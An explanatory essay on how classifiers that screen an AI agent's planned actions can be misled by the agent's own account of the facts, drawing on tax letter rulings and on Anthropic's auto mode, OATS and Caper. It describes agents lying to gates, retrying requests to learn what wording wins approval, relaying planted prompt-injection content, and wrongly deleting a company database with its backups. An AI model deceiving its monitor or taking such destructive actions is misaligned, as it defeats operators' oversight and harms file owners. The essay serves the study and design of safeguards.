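# AI conduct classifiers that must rule on facts the agent supplies

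## Why a verdict on conduct depends on facts the agent supplies

A conduct classifier is a model that labels an act an AI agent is planning as permitted or forbidden under a set of rules. An AI agent here means a system, usually a language model with access to tools, that carries out tasks on its own, such as running commands, sending messages, moving money or deleting files. The classifier is normally a second language model that receives the rules and a description of the act as text and returns a label, sometimes with reasons.

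*Norm Enforcement for AI Agents* (2026), a paper on groups of interacting agents, includes a minimal example. Its judge prompt has one slot for the system's norms and one for an agent's recent actions. The model must return 1 if there is a clear violation and 0 if there is none, using only the norms and actions provided and making no assumptions about the broader context. This judge evaluates past actions, whereas a conduct classifier rules on actions beforehand, but both take rules and a description and return a binary label.

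Public authorities have long issued advance rulings, which are answers about how the rules apply to an act that hasn't happened yet. Whoever asked may later rely on the answer. Tax and customs authorities issue such rulings (US letter rulings are one kind). For instance, an importer can ask how customs will treat a product before shipping it, and customs must then normally honour its answer for that importer. The answer covers only the transaction the importer described, so the protection is in doubt if the goods turn out to be different.

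Like the importer, an agent that asks for a verdict before it acts describes its own plan and circumstances. The operator, the person or firm that runs the agent and whom a court can hold liable for it, is often not watching at that moment. So the classifier's information may come largely from the party that wants the approval.

### The case for a shared source of verdicts

Gillian Hadfield, an economist and legal scholar at Johns Hopkins University, makes the fullest argument for having a common source of verdicts instead of relying on developers to train each agent to behave well. Her argument rests on a model that she and Barry Weingast, a political scientist, published in 2012. As *Normative Modules* (2024) summarises it, the model combines an enforcement mechanism with a "classification institution", which sorts all behaviour into punishable and not punishable. The sorting is common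 knowledge, meaning that everyone knows the verdict, knows that the others know it, and so on.

In AIhub's *Interview with Gillian Hadfield* (2025), Hadfield explains why self-interested agents would want such a thing. When one party causes trouble for two others with goals of their own, the two can deter it only by boycotting it together. To do that they must object to the same acts, and agents left to their own judgement will often disagree, particularly about anything new. Her example is a bow maker who has stopped making bows and now spends the day supervising apprentices. The group must decide whether this is idleness, which it punishes, or a useful new occupation. On her account, reaching the correct answer matters less than having most members accept the answer as fair and act on it together.

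A source's authority therefore depends on what agents expect of one another. In *Alignment is social*, a talk on AI alignment, Hadfield says that a council of elders or a supreme court is authoritative only because all the agents know that the others will look to it when they decide what to punish. The agents need not be human. If artificial agents gain from specialising and trading with one another, she argues, they too will need rules and some institution that classifies conduct under them. She makes an exception for a single superintelligence that needed nobody else, since it would have no reason to respond to these rules or the institution.

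A more practical argument is that no operator can write down in advance what an agent should do in every case. In *Building AI for the Democratic Matrix*, Hadfield, Trivedi and Hadfield-Menell (2026) consider an agent that picks suppliers for a large retailer. One supplier is accused of not paying taxes, another has a small-claims judgment against the retailer, and a local official wants a third dropped for opposing his re-election. The retailer's instructions cover only price, quality and reliability. They propose "Model Specification Institutions", bodies that would write standards through democratic procedures and answer agents' questions about them through a software interface at the moment of decision.

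This is mostly theory so far. In the talk, Hadfield described her laboratory's tests of whether language-model agents do better when prompted to attend to such institutions, but she presented the tests as work in progress and left open whether agents might manage without that help. The argument for coordination seems sound for agents that need one another. But it relies on onlookers being able to tell which verdict an act falls under. When the verdict depends on something only the requester has seen, onlookers can't tell whether the act broke the rule, even if they all know the rule.

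### What the rule says, and whether the facts hold

Every verdict on conduct has two parts. One is what the rule says. The other is whether the facts that trigger the rule hold in the case at hand. Hadfield and colleagues have a compact notation that makes the split visible. They write a classification scheme as a function

C: S × A → {0, 1}

where A is the set of possible actions and S is the set of possible states of the world. The label attaches to an action in a state, so the same action can be permissible in one state and impermissible in another.

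A classifier that depends on the agent's description receives a report ŝ instead of the true state s, and computes C(ŝ, a). Even if it applies C perfectly, its verdict is wrong whenever C(ŝ, a) differs from C(s, a), and knowing the rules better would not help it detect the error.

Suppose a company allows an agent to delete a storage folder only if the agent created it and nobody else uses it. An agent working for the company asks whether it may delete a folder. It states that the folder is named "scratch-07", that it created the folder, and that nobody else uses it.

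| Did the agent create it? | Does anybody else use it? | Folder's name | Correct verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | scratch-07 | Permitted |
| No | No | scratch-07 | Forbidden |
| Yes | Yes | scratch-07 | Forbidden |
| Yes | No | archive-07 | Permitted |

The top row is the case as the agent describes it. The verdict reverses if the statement about who created the folder or the statement about who uses it is false. A wrong name doesn't change the verdict, provided that the agent deletes the same folder. A controlling fact is one that would change the verdict if it were different, so creation and use are controlling facts here and the name is not.

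In a case with facts f₁ to fₙ, fact fᵢ is controlling if changing it alone flips the rule's output. Whether a fact is controlling therefore depends on the other facts. If the agent concedes that another team created the folder, the verdict is "forbidden" whatever the agent says about other users, so the statement about use is not controlling. A model can test for this without access to the storage system by reapplying the rule with one fact changed. So a classifier that cannot verify anything can still work out which of the agent's statements the verdict depends on, which is much better than treating the whole description as equally doubtful.

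A fact that is not controlling can still be evidence about one that is. For example, if a folder is named "payroll-backups", it is harder to believe that nobody else uses it. A description can also mislead by leaving things out. If a nightly backup job writes to the folder and the agent never mentions the job, the classifier is misinformed about how the folder is used, even if everything the agent says is true. "Misrepresentation" therefore covers both false and incomplete statements of a controlling fact, whether deliberate or mistaken.

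A classifier that applies a rule perfectly can still let through every act the rule forbids if it accepts false facts. Suppose it receives a thousand deletion requests, all with the same two assurances about creation and use, and in fifty of them one assurance is false. If the classifier accepts the assurances, it approves all thousand requests, including the fifty forbidden deletions. Its false-negative rate, the share of forbidden acts that it lets through, is 100 percent. A stronger model with the same inputs and the same trust in them would do no better.

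*How we built Claude Code auto mode*, an Anthropic engineering post from March 2026, describes a classifier that screens the actions of the company's coding agent. In most of the missed dangerous actions that the engineers examined, the classifier had correctly recognised the danger, such as a deletion or an overwritten history, but had misjudged whether something the user had said amounted to consent for that act. This differs somewhat from the folder problem, because the classifier could see the user's words and reading them is partly interpretation. Still, these misses suggest that recognising dangerous acts was easier than judging whether the user had consented to them.

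### Three ways a report comes to be false

The agent in the folder case may be lying. Its own records show that another team's process created the folder, and it says otherwise to get the deletion approved.

The agent may also have made an honest mistake, such as confusing the folder with one of a similar name that it created last week. Anthropic lists honest mistakes among its reasons for screening actions, and gives the example of an agent that wrongly takes a branch of a code repository to be its own. In another example, from the company's incident log, a user said "cancel my job", and the agent searched the computing cluster, chose the job with the closest name and tried to delete it, although it could have belonged to someone else. *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database* (Jacobs) reports a case from April 2026 in which the deletion went through. A coding agent erased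 the production database of PocketOS, which supplies software to car rental businesses, together with its backups, in nine seconds. The model's later explanation was that it had guessed and skipped verification, though this is also a self-report and deserves the same caution. If an agent asks for a verdict before acting on such a guess, the guess becomes one of the stated facts in the classifier's input.

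The last possibility is that the agent faithfully passed on false information it was given. A stale wiki page might list the folder as unused, or an attacker might have planted a file making it look unused. The planted file is a form of prompt injection, which means hiding text in material an agent will read in order to steer it. Another agent can also be the source. Anthropic notes that when one agent delegates work to another, the delegating agent's instruction takes the place of the user's message, so the task looks fully authorised to the agent receiving it even if no user asked for it.

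In all three cases the classifier may receive the same sentence, "I created this folder," which doesn't show whether the agent is lying, confused, or repeating a falsehood someone planted. The folder's real owner loses the same files each time, but the cause matters for the remedy. A penalty for false statements might deter a lie, and it might make a careless agent check again. An agent that has checked the only record available, and found a forged one, could do little differently.

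Anthropic did say in its post that it was not then seeing models pursue their own goals in practice, and that it had tuned its classifier towards overeager behaviour and honest mistakes. That is a reason to design for mistakes as well as lies. But because it is one developer's account of its own models in early 2026, it is a weak reason to assume that agents won't lie.

### Permission gates and protective rulings

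A verdict can decide whether an act runs, or it can protect the requester's side afterwards. A permission gate is a classifier that only decides whether the act runs. If a gate approves deleting a folder that turns out to belong to the finance department, the operator faces the resulting claim without any promise of protection from whoever runs the gate. With an advance ruling, the operator could show that the authority had already said the deletion was allowed.

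The classifiers now used in coding agents are gates, which only decide whether an action may run. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), the classifier has screened actions by default in new sessions on several of the company's subscription plans since 14 August, and an update of 22 October announced the same default for most Claude apps. The announcement warns that the mode "does not eliminate risk" and recommends that people review high-stakes changes themselves. It offers users no protection from liability for an act that the classifier lets through. OpenAI has a counterpart for its coding agent Codex. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen et al., 2026) describes a separate agent that takes over the user's job of approving actions that cross the boundary of the sandbox, the restricted area in which the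 coding agent may act freely. According to OpenAI's *Auto-review* documentation, the reviewer's task is to "decide whether a specific boundary-crossing action should run".

As of October 2026, no public or private authority appears to issue binding advance rulings to AI agents. The proposed Model Specification Institutions come closest, since they would answer agents' questions at the moment of decision. Most of that proposal concerns the rules a verdict applies rather than the facts, but it includes a state-run service through which agents could look up whether a valid court order exists. The institution would then supply that fact instead of the agent. An operator could rely on an answer as a defence only if a legislature gave it that force or the parties agreed to it by contract.

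A rulings system would first need a known party to whom a ruling can attach, and other current proposals address this need. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) points out that AI agents are not legal entities and proposes "identity binding", which links an agent or its actions to a person or corporation. Without such a link, a ruling protects nobody, and nobody loses anything when the authority withdraws it. *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance* (Hadfield, 2026) also calls for registration and identification of autonomous agents. An overview of proposals in the newsletter AI Frontiers, following a workshop Hadfield co-hosted in August 2026, covers IDs and registration, possible legal personhood for AIs, and controls on what agents can do within financial systems.

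The agent's statements would matter more if the system issued rulings. A false assurance to a gate gets one folder deleted. If the system also issued rulings, the same assurance might protect the operator against the folder's owner, unless the system could revoke that protection.

Anyone who designs such a system still has two questions to answer. The first is when the classifier should abstain, meaning give no verdict. When the verdict depends on a fact that only the agent has stated, the classifier could instead rule on the fact as stated, ignore the agent's account, or try to check it. The second is whether a ruling should be void if the agent's statement proves false, even when the agent only mistook one folder for another. Voiding the ruling would leave the operator where it would have stood had the agent never asked.

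## Ruling on the facts as stated, with the ruling conditional on them

Tax authorities often have to rule on facts they haven't verified, and they usually make the ruling conditional on those facts. The authority answers the legal question using the facts the taxpayer supplies and leaves checking them for later. If the facts turn out to be wrong, the taxpayer can no longer rely on the ruling. A conduct classifier could likewise return a verdict that holds only if the stated facts are true.

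This arrangement is useful because a taxpayer who is unsure of the law can supply the facts of its business to the authority's lawyers, who know the law but have never seen the taxpayer's books. In the US system, for the most part, the taxpayer bears the risk of errors in the facts and the authority bears the risk of errors in the law.

### The letter ruling, from request to examination

A letter ruling is a written answer from the US Internal Revenue Service (IRS) about the tax effects of a taxpayer's acts. The current procedure, Revenue Procedure 2026-1, appeared in the IRS's *Internal Revenue Bulletin* of 29 December 2025.

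Under section 7 of the procedure, the taxpayer begins by writing out all facts relating to the transaction, including the business reasons for it, and attaching true copies of the contracts and other relevant documents. Its own analysis must include any material fact in the attachments, so it can't disclose an unfavorable one only there. A taxpayer who wants a particular conclusion can also submit a summary of the facts it believes to be controlling. If the IRS accepts the summary, it rules on those facts and ordinarily copies them into the letter, but it may insist on a fuller statement.

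The taxpayer must then personally sign a declaration, under penalties of perjury, that the request contains all the relevant facts and that they are "true, correct, and complete" to the best of the signer's knowledge and belief. A lawyer or accountant cannot sign it for them. For a company, the signer must be an officer who has personal knowledge of the facts and whose duties go beyond obtaining the ruling. If essential information is missing, the IRS asks for it and closes the request unless the taxpayer answers within 21 days or gets an extension.

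The IRS can then rule without investigating. In one letter, the IRS (2019) answered an energy company that had built solar installations and claimed a 30 percent tax credit on their cost. A change of accounting method had since raised the recorded cost, and the company asked whether it could claim more credit on the increase. The IRS agreed that the law allowed this, but it took the facts "as represented" by the company and gave no opinion on whether the company had calculated the amounts correctly. It added that it had "not verified any of the material submitted" and could still do so in an examination.

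The checking happens if the IRS examines the tax return. The taxpayer must attach the ruling to the return, and the office that issued the ruling also sends a copy to the division that would examine it. Section 11.03 gives the examiners, whom the IRS calls the field office, four things to establish:

1. whether the return properly reflects the ruling's conclusions;
2. whether the taxpayer's representations were an accurate statement of the controlling facts;
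3. whether the taxpayer carried out the transaction substantially as proposed;
4. whether the law has changed in the meantime.

If the examiners think the IRS should revoke the ruling, they must refer the matter to the issuing office before going further. Otherwise they should apply the ruling.

### Wrong facts and wrong law

Under section 11.05, the IRS will revoke or modify a ruling retroactively if there has been "a misstatement or omission of controlling facts". It will do the same if the facts at the time of the transaction differ materially from those the ruling was based on, or if the controlling facts change during a continuing series of actions. After a retroactive revocation, the taxpayer can owe tax on a transaction that the ruling had cleared.

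Section 11.05 does not require intent, so a taxpayer who misread its own records loses the ruling just as one who lied does. The signer of the perjury declaration swears only to the best of their knowledge and belief, so the company could lose its ruling over an honest mistake that isn't perjury.

In a second letter applying this rule, the IRS (2019) retroactively revoked a 120-day extension it had given a taxpayer to make a tax election. The taxpayer's representative had stated that no affected return was under examination, before the IRS's appeals office or in court, but one was. The letter contains no finding that anybody meant to mislead. The IRS could presumably have found the error by checking its own files, yet it held the taxpayer to the statement. A taxpayer can ask the IRS to limit the retroactive effect of a revocation, and the IRS noted that it had statutory discretion to do so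 here but was choosing not to.

The IRS is more generous when the error is its own. Under section 11.06, a revocation for reasons other than the facts generally applies only to the future, provided that the law hasn't changed, the ruling concerned a proposed transaction, and the taxpayer relied on it in good faith and would suffer from a retroactive change. In February 2026 the IRS (2026) revoked the solar ruling without retroactive effect. In its letter, numbered 202619016, it made no complaint about the company's facts and explained that it was reconsidering its position.

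The taxpayer generally bears the cost of wrong facts and the IRS the cost of misreading the law, which seems sensible because each is responsible for the part it supplied. This doesn't settle whether a similar rule would make an agent truthful. The taxpayer is also protected only if it relied on the ruling. Under Section 11.10, a transaction completed before the ruling was issued gets no protection, so an agent that deleted a folder before asking would not be protected under this rule.

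A taxpayer who wants more certainty can ask for a closing agreement, which is the most final answer the IRS gives on a specific issue or liability. The IRS can revoke an ordinary letter ruling because it has changed its mind about the law, but it can reopen a closing agreement only if it shows fraud, malfeasance or misrepresentation of a material fact. The definition of a closing agreement doesn't settle whether an innocent misstatement counts as misrepresentation, and other legal systems also differ on this point.

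### Ruling on one part of a transaction

The IRS now lets some taxpayers vouch for legal conclusions as well as facts. Ordinarily it won't rule on only part of an integrated transaction, but *Rev. Proc. 2026-21* (2026) makes an exception for certain corporate transactions, such as spin-offs and reorganisations, in requests filed after 5 May 2026. A company may ask about a single "significant issue", a specific, unsettled point of law that helps determine how the transaction is taxed.

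If the company asks the IRS about one requirement of section 355 of the tax code, which covers spin-offs, it must represent that the transaction otherwise satisfies that section. If it asks about one part of a larger transaction, it must also represent what the relevant tax consequences of the whole transaction will be if the IRS grants the ruling. The company makes both representations to the best of its knowledge and belief. In its letter, the IRS will state that it gives no opinion on the overall tax consequences or on any issue or step that the ruling doesn't specifically address.

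This should make rulings quicker, which is what taxpayers had asked for, but it leaves a condition that is harder to check. A record can confirm or refute "I created this folder", but checking "the deletion otherwise complies with company policy" requires the analysis that the classifier skipped. An agent allowed to make the second statement would be doing much of the classifier's job. As a safeguard, the IRS reserves the right to rule on any other issue in the transaction, including against the taxpayer. Robert Liquerman, a special counsel at the IRS, told a conference in June that his office wanted that flexibility if it saw "an obvious concern", according to Bloomberg Tax's *IRS Cautions on Scope of ‘Significant-Issue’ Ruling Program* (2026).

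### The conditional verdict on the folder

If the agent from the earlier example asks whether it may delete "scratch-07", a classifier following the tax model would return, "Permitted if you created the folder and nobody else uses it."

In the notation introduced earlier, the conditional verdict describes the set of states in which the action is permitted:

P(a) = {s ∈ S : C(s, a) = 1}

The statement "if s is in P(a), then a is permitted" is true whatever the agent reported, so the classifier can now be wrong only about the rule. The agent's report becomes a separate claim that the true state is in P(a), and others can hold the operator to it.

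A classifier that tests one fact at a time can miss a condition its verdict depends on. Suppose the policy allows deletion if the agent created the folder or the owner agreed, and the agent claims both. The deletion is still allowed if only one claim is false, so neither fact counts as controlling when tested alone, but it is forbidden if both are false. The verdict must therefore include the whole condition ("if you created it or the owner agreed"), not just the facts that would change the verdict on their own.

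The later examination is easy to apply here. A checker would look up who created the folder, search the access logs for other users, and confirm that the agent deleted the folder it had described and that the policy had not changed. Timing matters, as in section 11.05. If another team starts saving files to the folder ten minutes after the verdict but before the deletion, the condition no longer holds when the agent deletes the folder, even though the agent told the truth when it asked.

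The signature is more difficult. The IRS wants it from a person who knows the facts and whom a court can punish for lying about them. With an AI agent, there may be no one who meets both conditions. The agent has looked at the folder but can't be prosecuted for perjury, while the operator, whom a court can hold liable, may never have heard of scratch-07. The operator could promise in advance to stand behind whatever its agent states, which would be a useful guarantee but wouldn't give the operator any knowledge of the facts.

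A dishonest agent can also learn from a conditional verdict what to say. If the agent admits that another team created the folder, and the classifier replies that deletion would be permitted had the agent created it, the agent can ask again and claim that it did. IRS staff may similarly tell taxpayers whether minor changes to a transaction would produce a favourable ruling. But the IRS has several rules that make it harder to try different versions of a request until one succeeds. It won't rule on hypothetical situations or alternative plans. A request must disclose earlier requests on the same or a similar issue, including withdrawn ones. And if a taxpayer withdraws a request after the IRS has formed an adverse opinion, the IRS generally notifies the officials who examine the taxpayer's returns, unless the taxpayer states that it is abandoning the transaction. Because an agent can repeat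 a request with little effort, a classifier would need some equivalent, such as a log that links every request about the same folder.

### Checking afterwards, and putting things right

The main objection to the tax model is that it works only where somebody checks the facts afterwards and the harm can still be undone. A condition that nobody checks does not restrain anyone willing to lie, and revoking the ruling achieves little if the damage is permanent. Tax harm can often be undone because it is usually unpaid money, which the authority can collect later if the limitation period has not expired.

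Tax is less reassuring on the first count. The IRS audited 0.3 percent of individual returns for 2018, according to Kiplinger's *Fewer IRS Audits Doesn't Mean It's a Tax Cheat Free-For-All*. The Treasury's inspector general found that new audits of individual returns fell by 30 percent between fiscal years 2024 and 2025, according to CFO Brew's *IRS audit revenue fell 35% in FY 2025*.

*Does Voluntary Private Tax Disclosure Reduce IRS Audit Risk?* (2026), a working paper on US public companies, finds that companies that ask for rulings face a lower risk of audit afterward, even though they have drawn attention to their own uncertain positions. After a company first disclosed a letter ruling, its likelihood of audit fell by 3.9 percentage points from a baseline of 16.9 percent, relative to a control group weighted to resemble it. The researchers found no such fall after rulings from foreign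 tax authorities or opinion letters from law and accounting firms. This suggests that the IRS was responding to what the companies had told it, and that the companies hadn't merely become more cautious.

That evidence is far from conclusive. Companies choose whether to seek a ruling, the researchers could see only the rulings and audits that companies disclosed, and the effect was statistically clear only in the smaller half of the firms. The working paper also cites Gardner, Polk and Yazzie (2025), who found the opposite, with ruling requests drawing more scrutiny. Neither finding shows how often examiners test the representations behind a ruling. But with a baseline near 17 percent, it would be rash to assume that anyone checks most of them, even allowing for later audits that cover earlier years.

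A little arithmetic shows why the objection needs both of its halves. Let p be the share of approved requests that contain a false controlling fact, and H the harm from each. Let q be the share of these cases that later checks catch, and r the share of the harm that somebody can make good once a case comes to light. The average loss per approved request that nobody makes good is then

L = pH(1 − qr)

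Because q and r multiply, a high value of one is worthless if the other is zero. Take the thousand deletion requests from the earlier example, fifty of them with a false assurance, and suppose each wrongful deletion costs the folder's owner $1,000. If later checks catch 17 percent of the false assurances and every file in those cases is recoverable, $41,500 of the $50,000 loss remains. If the files are gone for good and nobody pays, the whole $50,000 remains however many checks there are. (This treats p as fixed, although the threat of losing a ruling might lower it.)

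Agents could do better than taxpayers on q. Their actions often leave logs, and a program could compare every deletion with the folder's creation record, provided the agent can't tamper with the logs and they aren't deleted with the folder. But if the comparison takes a second, there is little reason to wait until after the deletion, when it can no longer prevent the loss. Checking later makes more sense for facts that take time to establish, such as whether any of five teams still needs the folder.

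As for r, the PocketOS deletion removed the backups along with the database, so withdrawing the permission would restore nothing. Operators can sometimes make an act reversible. For example, the agent could move the folder to a holding area for thirty days, and a person or program could check the condition before the files are deleted. The tax model probably works best outside tax in cases like this. It doesn't help with a message the recipient has already read or a payment to a thief.

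The objection also affects protective rulings and permission gates differently. If the agent's statement was false, a protective ruling no longer applies, and the folder's owner can claim against the operator. This can work even after a permanent deletion, as long as money is adequate compensation and the operator can pay it. A permission gate, however, must either allow the deletion or block it. If it treats "permitted if you created it" as permission because the agent has said it created the folder, it does no better than a classifier that accepts the agent's statements as true.

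Defenders of the tax model can reply that it makes rulings cheaper, because the IRS doesn't have to send an examiner before each one, and that it spares honest requesters the wait. The IRS charges a standard fee of $43,700, with reduced fees of $3,450 for requesters whose gross income is below $400,000 and $9,775 for those below $10 million. The National Taxpayers Union, an advocacy group, points out in *How IRS Fee Increases Are Hurting Tax Compliance and Administration* that requests declined between 2010 and 2023 amid repeated fee increases. The IRS charges these fees while taking the facts largely on trust, and investigating them first would presumably raise the price. For a classifier, skipping the investigation saves a lot of work if somebody would have to interview five teams to establish a fact, and almost none if the answer is in a log.

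Conditional rulings also state the law publicly. The IRS makes the text of its letter rulings public after removing identifying details. Other taxpayers can't rely on them or cite them as precedent, but they can see how the IRS applies the law to a given set of facts. Other agents would learn very little from a bare "permitted" for scratch-07. If the ruling is "permitted if you created it and nobody else uses it", they learn the rule, and the folder's real owner learns which facts to dispute. The ruling stays true even if this agent lied. This partly meets Hadfield's requirement that onlookers be able to recognise a violation, although somebody must still be able to see the facts.

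This reply is a good argument for attaching conditions to verdicts, but a much weaker one for letting an act run on the agent's word. The gate can reasonably let an act run if it is reversible and somebody will check it in time. Before a permanent deletion, the classifier needs another way to handle the agent's account.

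## Judging the act and ignoring what the agent says

Another approach is to hide the agent's account from the classifier. The classifier then judges only the action and the user's request, so an assurance such as "I created this folder" can't affect the verdict. The main working example is auto mode, the permission gate in Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code.

### What the auto mode classifier receives

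The transcript of a Claude Code session contains the user's messages, the agent's messages, its tool calls (the commands and requests it sends to other programs) and their output. Anthropic explained in its March 2026 post that the classifier receives only the user's messages and the tool calls. Anthropic also removes the description the agent attaches to each call, leaving only the part that will run.

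Anthropic removes the agent's messages because the agent could use them to persuade the classifier to reach a wrong verdict. For example, Anthropic says an agent might write "this target is definitely agent-owned", which is almost the claim in the folder example. An honestly mistaken agent can also mislead the classifier, because its explanation contains the same error as its act and so can't be used to check it.

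Bayes' rule, the formula for updating a probability on new evidence, makes the argument more exact. Let M mean that the agent created the folder, and m that it says it did. Then

P(M | m) / P(not M | m) = [P(M) / P(not M)] × [P(m | M) / P(m | not M)]

If the agent is equally likely to make the statement whether it is true or false, the last ratio is 1 and the statement leaves the odds unchanged. In the earlier example, all thousand deletion requests came with the same two assurances, so a classifier trying to pick out the fifty bad requests would lose nothing by ignoring them. The argument for ignoring what the agent says is weaker for candid agents. If an agent usually admits that a folder isn't its own, its claim to own one is some evidence that it does.

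Anthropic removes tool output mainly as a defence against prompt injection. Suppose a file contains instructions to send the user's stored passwords to a web address, and the agent tries to follow them. The classifier never receives the file, but it can still detect that the user didn't ask for this. There is little direct evidence of how much this protection adds. In a test that Anthropic commissioned from Trajectory Labs, none of 720 injection attempts succeeded against Claude models in auto mode, compared with 5.83 percent against an OpenAI model under Auto-review. But attacks on Anthropic's latest models succeeded only 0.09 percent of the time even with permission checks switched off, so the result mostly reflects the models' own resistance to injection.

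When Anthropic also gave the classifier the agent's messages and the tool output, it did worse on a test set of overeager actions, in which an agent tries to help but does more than the user would approve. Anthropic's explanation is that a shorter transcript is easier to read and leaves less room for the agent's framing. A version that received only tool calls missed the fewest dangerous actions, but it blocked things that users had plainly requested. Anthropic published no figures for these variants and added the messages and output together, so this is weaker evidence than an experiment that changes only the agent's self-report.

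### How often the classifier is wrong

The classifier works in two stages. A fast filter, which Anthropic tuned to err towards blocking, gives a yes or no without reasoning. If it flags an action, the model looks at the same input again and reasons before deciding. Anthropic's March figures were:

| Test set | Cases | Error measured | Fast filter alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real tool calls by Anthropic employees | 10,000 | False positives | 8.5% | 0.4% |
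| Real overeager actions | 52 | False negatives | 6.6% | 17% |
| Synthetic attempts to leak data | 1,000 | False negatives | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The 0.4 percent is about 40 blocked calls in 10,000. A wrong block usually does little harm, because the agent receives the reason and can try something safer. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code escalates to the user.

The 17 percent is about nine misses out of 52, so the 95 percent confidence interval is wide, from roughly 8 to 30 percent. That interval accounts only for chance, not for how the cases were selected. They came from sessions in which an employee refused the action or somebody flagged it later, so the sample leaves out any dangerous actions that nobody noticed.

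In August 2026 Anthropic compared the classifier with human approvers. A research vendor recruited 1,053 paid testers to do coding work in a test environment. In each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. The testers refused it in 143 cases (13.6 percent), while auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands (89 percent). The testers' refusal rate fell from about 17 percent early in a session to about 5 percent after fifty or more prompts.

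This is good evidence that people stop reading permission prompts, but weaker evidence about the folder problem, because the planted commands were clearly dangerous and the testers had no project of their own at stake. Anthropic also examined real sessions that its safety systems had flagged, and found serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for in 6.3 percent of the manually approved sessions and 2.4 percent of those in auto mode, although people who chose auto mode may have been doing different work.

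*Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested auto mode on 253 state-changing actions from tasks written to leave the target or the risk unclear. The false-negative rate was 81.0 percent for auto mode as a whole and 70.3 percent on the 160 actions that its classifier reviewed.

### When a true claim earns nothing

Anthropic concedes that if an agent acts on "job abc123" and the user never named that job, the classifier can't tell whether the agent looked it up or invented it. This is because Anthropic removes the tool output, which would contain the answer.

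Suppose the agent in the folder example did create scratch-07 last week, has just searched the access log and found no other users, and truthfully reports both facts. The classifier receives only the deletion command and the user's request to free up some disk space. Under Anthropic's rules, whatever the agent chooses for itself is unauthorised until the user says otherwise, so the classifier should block the deletion. The verdict would be the same if the agent had made up both facts.

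The classifier can still get facts from sources other than the agent's statements. If the agent created the folder earlier in the same session, the classifier can see the command that created it, but not whether the command succeeded. The user can also vouch for a fact. According to Anthropic's documentation, a user's message can establish that a code repository is public, but the classifier doesn't see the output of a command that checks this. Users and administrators can list trusted repositories, storage and internal services in their settings. The classifier ignores such lists in the repository's own settings files, because those files could otherwise set the repository's permissions.

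Anthropic has also begun to give the classifier some facts directly, rather than relying on the agent for them. The classifier now receives the repository's current status before a command that could discard unsaved changes to code. Anthropic added this kind of context after Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, tested auto mode with synthetic attacks. Together with new rules on handling data, the added context helped cut the miss rate on those attacks from 12 to 7 percent.

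When no other source supplies the fact, the classifier must treat all requests that look alike in the same way. Blocking all thousand deletion requests would stop the fifty forbidden ones, but it would also stop the 950 permitted ones, which makes the false-positive rate 100 percent. If a share m of such requests is forbidden, each wrongful deletion costs H and each needless block costs b, then blocking is cheaper when

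mH > (1 − m)b

With m at 5 percent and H at $1,000, blocking is cheaper as long as a needless block costs less than about $53. The cost is well under that if the user can settle the matter in a minute, but it may be higher if the agent is working overnight and a block wastes eight hours.

Removing the agent's messages also removes its admissions. If an agent writes "this folder seems to belong to another team, but I need the space", the classifier never receives the best evidence against the agent's request. Anthropic treats monitoring of the agent's reasoning as a separate, complementary safeguard. That seems right, because a statement against the agent's own request deserves more trust than one in its favour. For the same reason, the case for exclusion applies mainly to statements that would help the agent get approval.

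### A gate with no model to persuade

Taneja and Weber (2026), in *Scan the Skill, Govern the Action*, go further by removing the language model from the decision. They work at Pheo, which develops the system they describe, OATS (Open Agent Trust System). They tested it on agents that follow "skills", downloadable packages of instructions for particular tasks.

The deciding function in OATS reads a command and assigns it to one of 33 classes according to its consequences, such as "destructive command" or "credential access":

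ρ: Σ* → C

Here Σ* is the set of all possible command strings and C is the set of classes. If a command fits several classes, ρ returns the most severe, and if it fits none, ρ returns a general class for shell commands. A skill's description is never an input to ρ, so neither reassuring wording nor an honest explanation can change the result. One of the paper's examples is an installer from a genuine software company. The skill describes it accurately, but many operators would still not let an agent run it unattended.

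OATS relies on a record of past approvals instead of what the agent says. A ledger counts how many times in a row a person has approved a given class of action on a given resource. By default, after ten approvals in a row, the agent can take that class of action on that resource without asking. Thirteen severe classes, including destructive commands, never qualify for this exemption.

Taneja and Weber argue that their own default is too lenient. To rule out a failure rate above ε with 95 percent confidence, an operator needs N approvals without a failure, where (1 − ε)ᴺ ≤ 0.05. Ten approvals leave open a failure rate as high as 25.9 percent, and ruling out a rate above 5 percent takes 59 approvals. They also note that a person reviewed every action in the record, so a clean record may reflect the reviewer's care rather than the agent's reliability.

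In a live test of OATS, an agent followed 53 skills whose instructions included an action from the severe classes, though a public registry's scanners had cleared them. The agent attempted such an action with 23 of the skills, and OATS held or blocked it every time. With no track record to draw on, OATS also interrupted the agent an average of 3.2 times per skill, mostly over ordinary shell commands.

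OATS therefore gives the command to delete scratch-07 the same class whoever created the folder. If that class is "destructive command", a person has to decide every time. Taneja and Weber also acknowledge that OATS can't detect "harm that never becomes an action". For example, an agent might have far more access to private data than its task requires, even though no single command looks excessive.

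### Consent, ownership and purpose

One objection to judging only the act is that many rules depend on facts the act doesn't show. For example, a payment looks the same whether or not the account holder agreed to it, and a deletion looks the same no matter who owns the files.

Consent is the easiest of these facts for auto mode to check, because the user usually gives it in a message to the agent, and the classifier can read that message. The classifier still sometimes misjudges consent. "Clean up the PR", a request to tidy a set of proposed code changes, doesn't clearly authorise overwriting the project's history. The agent's opinion would hardly help, since the agent acted on its own reading of the request. Consent from anyone else is harder to check. If the finance department agreed to a deletion by email, the agent reads that email as tool output and the classifier never receives it.

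Running a command can reveal facts that are missing from its text. Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Shall We Approve?*, describe a standard command for clearing out build files that deletes only files the next build will recreate in one project, but deletes the source code in another project with a different build script. Their system, Caper, first runs each command in an isolated copy of the workspace, with no outside network access. It then gives a separate model a short report of what changed. If that model blocks the command, Caper restores the earlier state.

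To test this, they built 102 dangerous tasks in which a tool deletes or overwrites a file it should leave alone. Each had a harmless twin with the same request and command but safe code inside the tool. They ran auto mode on these tasks, though with another company's model as the classifier, and 62.7 percent of the dangerous ones ended in harm. Replacing the built-in classifier with Caper cut this to 6.9 percent.

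Wu and colleagues also varied what Caper's approving model could read:

| What the model read | Dangerous tasks ending in harm | Harmless twins blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Command only | 44.1% | 52.0% |
| Full dialogue | 17.6% | 61.8% |
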